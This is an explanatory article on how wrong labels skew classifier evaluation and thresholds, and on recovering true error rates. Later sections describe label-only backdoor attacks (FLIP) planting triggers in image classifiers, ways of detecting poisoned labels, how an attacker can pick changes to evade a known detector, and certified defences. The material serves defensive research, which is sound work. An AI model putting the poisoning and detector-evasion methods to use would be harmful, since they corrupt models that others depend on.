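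A very high test score can be a sign that a model is reproducing wrong labels. On the scanned documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, the leading model matches 98.8% of the test labels, but about 10.5% of the labels in the whole collection are wrong. If the test set has a similar error rate, the model's true accuracy can't be above about 91%, and it must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. One possible reason is that 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Successive versions of one leading model differ by as little as 0.19 points, so the higher-scoring version could be the one that reproduces more errors.

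### When balanced error fails too

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled a test of whether models see objects that aren't there. Each question asks whether an image contains a certain object. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, and removed questions with no clear answer. The ranking by F1 changed a lot, and the leader fell to tenth of 17. Their counts also give the balanced error, shown here for five of the models:

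| Model | Balanced error, original labels | Balanced error, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-8B | 9.5% (1st) | 5.2% (2nd) |
| Ovis2-4B | 9.7% (2nd) | 5.1% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 10.5% (3rd) | 7.4% (10th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 10.6% (4th) | 5.3% (3rd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 11.5% (13th) | 6.4% (4th) |

Many of the wrong "yes" labels were on look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle" or a mouse and keyboard labelled "laptop". A model that readily answers "yes" to look-alikes is marked correct on these questions, and InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" more often than the other four models. Random errors within each class could not have reordered the models this way. Removing the unclear questions probably also affected the order, and the counts are not enough to separate the two effects.

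In the running example, the effect is extreme when the 450 changed labels are those of the classifier's false alarms. Its measured balanced error is then 3.4%, while its true balanced error is 7.5%. A second classifier that misses the same 100 harmful messages but raises no false alarms is clearly better, with a true balanced error of 5%. On the changed labels, however, its measured balanced error is 19%, because the 450 relabelled messages it correctly lets through count as misses.

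### Thresholds that must meet a limit

Teams often choose a threshold by capping the worse kind of error and then minimizing the other. Label noise can lead them to the wrong threshold even if it doesn't change how any models rank by AUC.

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, give an example that can be put in medical terms. Suppose a program scores how healthy a scan looks and calls it healthy if the score is above a cut-off. Scans with tumours score 0 on average and healthy scans score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With correct labels, a cut-off of 1.64 misses 5% of the tumours and wrongly flags 36% of the healthy scans.

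Now suppose that 15% of the scans labelled "tumour" are really healthy. Most of them score high, as healthy scans do, and each one that the program correctly calls healthy counts as a missed tumour. To bring the measured miss rate down to 5%, the developer has to raise the cut-off to 2.52. The true miss rate is then only 0.6%, and the program flags 70% of the healthy scans. Its scores haven't changed, so they still rank the scans as well as before.

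A better classifier would hardly help. By the formula for the measured FNR, the mislabelled healthy scans alone contribute α·(1 − FPR) to it. To keep the measured FNR within a limit L, any classifier must therefore have

FPR ≥ 1 − L/α

With a limit of 5% and an α of 15%, even a classifier that could separate the two groups perfectly would have to flag two-thirds of the healthy scans. In the running example with random changes, a team that limited the measured FNR to 10% would have to flag at least 68% of the harmless messages. On the true labels, the classifier already meets that limit while flagging 5% of the harmless messages.

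Yao and colleagues propose a method that corrects for the contamination, but the user must supply estimates that don't overstate how many labels are wrong. Even unbiased estimates will sometimes be too high, and the corrected threshold may then break the true limit.

Random errors in the "harmful" labels make the threshold too strict, but errors that match the classifier's mistakes can make it too lax. When the 450 changed labels match the false alarms, the measured FPR is 0%. A team that allows a 5% FPR could then lower its threshold until the classifier flagged about 428 more harmless messages, which would bring the true FPR to almost 10%.

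A developer can still find the threshold that minimises the balanced error when labels are randomly flipped. The rule is to flag every message whose estimated probability of being harmful exceeds the overall share of messages labelled "harmful". In the running example, relabelling 5% of the harmless messages raises that share from 10% to 14.5%. A model that has learned the changed labels gives a score of 14.5% to messages that used to get 10%, so the developer flags the same messages without knowing the flip rate. Menon and colleagues checked this by training and tuning small neural networks on corrupted labels and testing them on clean ones. With 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives mislabelled, the balanced error rose from 3.6% to 4.1% on handwritten digits and from 6.9% to 10.5% on a spam data set.

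### Which choices to trust

The favourable theorems and the unfavourable audits mostly concern different kinds of noise:

| Wrong labels in the held-out data | Ranking by balanced error or AUC | Ranking by accuracy | Threshold set to meet a limit on FPR or FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same flip rate in both classes | Kept | Kept | Usually wrong |
| Random, different flip rates | Kept | Close rivals can swap | Right only if every example carrying the relevant label truly belongs to that class |
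| Concentrated on certain examples | Can change | Can change | Can be too strict or too lax |

The first two rows assume enough data and flip rates that add up to less than 1. A developer can't tell from the noisy labels alone which row applies, but knowing how the labels were changed helps. Random flips made by a script belong in the first two rows. Mistakes by annotators who confuse look-alikes belong in the third, as do changes that follow a rule the classifier can learn.

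If the noise is random within each class, Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, recommends training a ranking model on the noisy data and collecting a small clean set to choose the threshold. To limit the FNR to 5%, a team can use 59 randomly chosen, correctly labelled harmful messages that were not used for training. If it sets the threshold just low enough to catch them all, it can be 95% confident that the true FNR is at most 5%, because a classifier that misses more than 5% of harmful messages has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. With more clean examples, the team can allow a few misses and raise fewer false alarms.

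## Can changed labels be found, and the true error rates recovered?

A team that kept its original labels can restore them and test again. Without them, it can sometimes calculate the true error rates from the measured ones. This works if the changes were random within each class and the team knows the contamination shares of the "harmful" labels (α) and the "harmless" ones (β). The formulas for the measured FPR and FNR are then two equations with two unknowns. Menon and colleagues give the solution in matrix form, which written out is

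true FPR = [(1 − α)·(measured FPR − β) + β·(measured FNR − α)] / (1 − α − β)

true FNR = [(1 − β)·(measured FNR − α) + α·(measured FPR − β)] / (1 − α − β)

In the running example, 450 random changes gave an α of 0.310, a β of 0, a measured FPR of 5.0% and a measured FNR of 36.4%. From these values, the equations recover the true rates, an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%.

The equations fail when the changed labels match the classifier's own mistakes. The measured FPR is then 0% and the measured FNR 6.9%, and the equations give an FNR of −35%. A negative rate is impossible, so an input or assumption must be wrong, and here it is the assumption that the labels were changed at random. If the 450 mislabelled messages were a random selection of harmless ones, a classifier with a low FPR would let nearly all of them through. Those apparent misses alone would put the measured FNR at about 31%, well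 above the 6.9% measured.

The equations can give possible error rates even when the assumption is false. The table shows the rates they give as more of the 450 changes fall on the classifier's false alarms. The true FPR is 5% and the true FNR is 10% in every row.

| Changes that fall on false alarms | Corrected FPR | Corrected FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 (the average if random) | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 1.8% |
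| 225 | 2.6% | −11.3% |
| 450 | 0% | −35.0% |

In the second row, the classifier appears to miss fewer than one in 50 harmful messages, and nothing looks wrong. The corrected FNR becomes negative only if at least 118 of the changed labels, about a quarter, belong to false alarms.

Chance can also produce a slightly negative rate. Dividing by 1 − α − β magnifies the sampling error in the measured rates, here by a factor of 1.45. Chance could therefore explain a corrected FNR of −1%, but not one of −35%.

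### Estimating the shares from the model's scores

The team may not know α and β. Menon and colleagues show how to estimate them from the corrupted data alone, if some messages are certainly harmless and others certainly harmful. The scores of a model that has learned the corrupted probabilities then run from ρ−, for the certainly harmless messages, to 1 − ρ+, for the certainly harmful ones. Let L be the lowest score, H the highest, and s the share of all messages labelled "harmful". Then

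α = L·(H − s) / [s·(H − L)]

β = (1 − H)·(s − L) / [(1 − s)·(H − L)]

In the running example, L is 0.05, H is 1 and s is 0.145, which gives the correct α of 0.31 and β of 0.

The result depends heavily on the lowest score. Suppose that even the most innocent message has a 2% chance of being harmful. L is then 0.069, and the formula gives an α of 0.44. With that α, the corrected FNR is −9%, even though the changes were random. An impossible rate can therefore come from a bad estimate of the shares as well as from changes that weren't random.

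The type of model matters too. Logistic regression can produce scores close to 0 and 1 however many labels were flipped, so the range of its scores is a poor guide to the flip rates. A network that has memorised its labels has the same problem. Menon and colleagues recommend a flexible model, with its settings chosen by how well it predicts held-out corrupted labels. They also suggest taking the range from fresh examples, which need no labels, and using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the lowest and highest scores, since one odd score could distort the result.

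The method was tested on standard data sets, each corrupted 100 times at every noise level. Its estimates of the flip rates were only mildly biased when those rates were low and varied more when they were high. Rough estimates were often good enough for choosing a threshold. On spam data with 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives flipped, the classifier's error rate was 10.8% with estimated flip rates and 10.3% with the exact ones.

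### Relabelling a random sample

It is safer to have people relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. Suppose they check 500 messages labelled "harmful", drawn from a large pool, and find that 31% are harmless. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, which is enough to change the corrected FNR from about 15% (if α is 27%) to about 5% (if α is 35%).

The team can do better by scoring the classifier directly on the relabelled messages. About 345 of the 500 are truly harmful. If the classifier misses 10% of these, the margin of error on that rate is about 3 points either way. The team also doesn't need to assume anything about which labels someone changed.

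It assumes that few of the messages labelled "harmless" are harmful, so the team should sample those messages as well. Even if reviewers find no errors in a sample of 500, β could be as high as 0.6%. In the running example, that would be 51 mislabelled harmful messages, and if the classifier missed them all, its FNR would be 14%.

A team that corrects a threshold with the method of Yao and colleagues should use a value of α from the low end of the margin, such as 27%.

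The sample has to be random. Suppose a detection program flags 300 of 1,450 "harmful" labels as suspicious, and reviewers find that 240 of them, or 80%, are wrong. That rate applies only to the flagged labels. To estimate α, the reviewers also need a random sample of the other 1,150. If 37 out of 200 are wrong there, about 213 of the 1,150 probably are. The total is then about 453 wrong labels out of 1,450, or 31%.

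Some automatic methods estimate flip rates without any such sample. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-repair program called CANOLA. It collects examples whose labels match its own models' predictions, trains a model on them, and compares that model's predictions with all the labels. If the models have learned the rule behind the changes, the changed labels will match their predictions and count as clean, and the estimated flip rate will be too low. In tests on six data sets, CANOLA reduced the share of wrong labels by about 25% on average, so most of the errors remained.

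If nobody can estimate the shares or relabel a sample, the team can only calculate bounds, as Fogliato and colleagues did for hidden reoffenders.

### Finding individual changed labels

Correcting the error rates does not repair the training data. For that, the team has to find the changed labels, and there are three common tests:

- Confident learning divides the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. It looks for labels that conflict with these predictions.
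- Neighbour disagreement takes the training examples most similar to a given one, often 20 of them, and measures what share have a different label.
- The class-average test compares an example with the average of each class. A label is suspicious if another class's average is a better match than that of the labelled class.

The last two tests need a measure of similarity. For images, it is usually based on a neural network's features, the numbers the network uses internally to represent an image. Dey and Islam tested how much the choice of network matters. They used FLIP, the label-only trigger attack, to make a CIFAR-10 classifier mistake dogs for cats, again with 1,500 changed labels. They ran the same neighbour test on features from three networks and measured the AUC, here the probability that a random changed label looks more suspicious than a random unchanged one.

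| Source of the features | AUC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the changed labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Network trained on the original labels | 0.995 |

The test did little better than guessing when it used features from the network trained on the changed labels. That network had learned to fit a dog labelled "cat" by representing the image much as it represents cats, so the dog's nearest neighbours were cats and the label looked normal. The last row is only a control, since a team with the original labels would not need to search for changes. The two classifiers had the same design and training procedure, so the comparison shows that the changed labels caused the failure.

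DINOv2 may work less well on other data because it was trained on web images that resemble CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam did not test it on images unlike those, such as medical scans.

### Better detection, worse protection

Dey and Islam also deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the classifier. Every test in this comparison used DINOv2 features and deleted 2,728 images. Without deletions, the trigger worked on about 95% of dogs.

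| Test | AUC | Dogs with the trigger classified as cats after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The class-average test had the lowest AUC but gave the safest model. The AUC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but the team deletes only those at the top, where this test was much better at finding changed labels. A network trained on the original labels classified 6.1% of these dogs as cats. The rate was higher even after the best of the three clean-ups, so the attack was still partly working.

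When the attack aimed to make the classifier label trucks as deer, the class-average test deleted 2,981 images, after which the trigger worked on only 0.2% of trucks. SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the features of the network trained on the changed labels, reduced this to about 1% but deleted 10,000 images. Trucks look so unlike deer that every truck labelled "deer" stands out, whereas some dogs can pass for cats.

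An attacker who knows which test the team uses can choose label changes that avoid it. When an attacker did this for the class-average test, that test found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while neighbour disagreement found 58.5%. But switching tests did not make the retrained classifier clearly safer. In a related comparison, where each test was used to delete 5% of the data, the trigger succeeded 24% of the time with the class-average test and 22% with neighbour disagreement, a difference that could be due to chance. Dey and Islam used one image collection, one network design and one attack size, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

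### Searching a model that has memorised the labels

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a network even though it was trained on the wrong labels. The method, called a label-swap audit, uses each example's gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would make the network fit that example better.

Let p be the probability that the network gives to an example's label. The gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks towards zero as the network memorises the label. This is why methods that rely on the size of the error can miss a memorised wrong label. The audit divides each gradient by its total size, which cancels the factor 1 − p and leaves only the pattern of changes across the parameters. It compares that pattern with the average for each class, finds the closest other class, and recalculates the gradient as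 if the example had that label. If the new label fits better than the old one, the audit flags the example.

A cat labelled "dog" has a pattern that matches neither dogs nor cats, but when the calculation treats it as a cat, its pattern resembles those of other cats. This only works if the audit uses layers before the final classification layer. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, the average AUC was 0.958 using the last four blocks of layers, but 0.654 using only the classification layer. The low figure fits Dey and Islam's finding that training on wrong labels spoils a network's final features.

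Li and colleagues tested the audit on asymmetric noise, in which 40% of the labels in each affected class change to one similar class. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| | Label-swap audit | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUC | 0.992 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10, flagged labels that were wrong | 96% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, AUC | 0.935 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-100, flagged labels that were wrong | 95% | 56% |

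Confident learning probably struggles here because its models learn the same consistent mistake from the rest of the data. On the 11 other sets of noisy labels, confident learning and the label-swap audit did not differ significantly in AUC. The number of labels confident learning flagged was closer to the true number of wrong labels, at 93% of it, compared with 74% for the audit. But confident learning took about 23 minutes and four extra rounds of training, while the audit took 14 seconds.

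Li and colleagues describe the share of flagged labels as a lower bound on the share that are wrong, because the audit misses many errors but raises few false alarms. It mostly misses confusions between similar classes. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the errors that confused unrelated classes, but only 28% of those that confused classes in the same group, such as two kinds of tree.

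The audit was weaker on text. In a collection of news articles with 37% wrong labels, it flagged at most 1% of the labels when it examined one of the three language models. The share it flags also isn't always a lower bound on the share that are wrong. In one run on pairs of questions, it flagged 46.7% of the labels when only 38.8% were wrong. Li and colleagues tested the audit on human mistakes and random changes, but not on labels changed by an attacker trying to avoid it.

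Removing the flagged examples and retraining improved accuracy in all 22 image experiments, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

Adding clean data, an alternative to deleting suspicious examples, can strengthen a hidden trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label "7". At first, the patch made it mistake 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%, probably because the contrast taught the classifier that the patch, not the digit, went with the label "7". Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. This attack also edited the images, so clean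 data might not strengthen a trigger planted through labels alone.

### Guarantees against a limited number of changes

A certificate against label poisoning doesn't require finding the changed labels. It guarantees that a model's answer for one particular input would stay the same no matter which training labels an attacker changed, up to a stated number. This also applies to labels that may already be corrupted. If a team's labels include at most 100 changes, and the certificate for an image covers 100, the original labels would have produced the same answer.

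One way to get such a guarantee is to divide the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, train a classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote. Each changed label can affect only one vote. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on an image, with 601 for "truck" and 300 for "deer". Even if 150 votes switch from truck to deer, truck still wins by 451 to 450, so changing any 150 labels can't change the answer.

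This calculation assumes that a single changed label is enough to switch a vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes it would take to switch each vote. It uses very wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model. In the simplest case, with two classes, each training label pushes the answer one way or the other by an amount that depends on the images but not on the labels. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that push hardest for the current answer until the answer changes, so counting those flips gives the exact limit.

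On CIFAR-10, one version with ten classifiers had a median limit of 219 label changes, meaning that at least half of the correctly classified test images would still be classified correctly after that many. With 1,000 classifiers, the median was 173, so dividing the data more finely weakened the guarantee. For a single model trained on all the data, some correct answers could still be guaranteed after 1,000 changes, or 2% of the labels.

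FLIP's main attack changed 1,500 labels, more than any of these limits. Each certificate also covers only the exact input it was calculated for, so a guarantee for an ordinary picture of a truck doesn't extend to the same picture with a trigger added. The method assumes that the attacker hasn't altered the training images. Its limits are exact only for infinitely wide networks, so they are approximations for networks of ordinary size.
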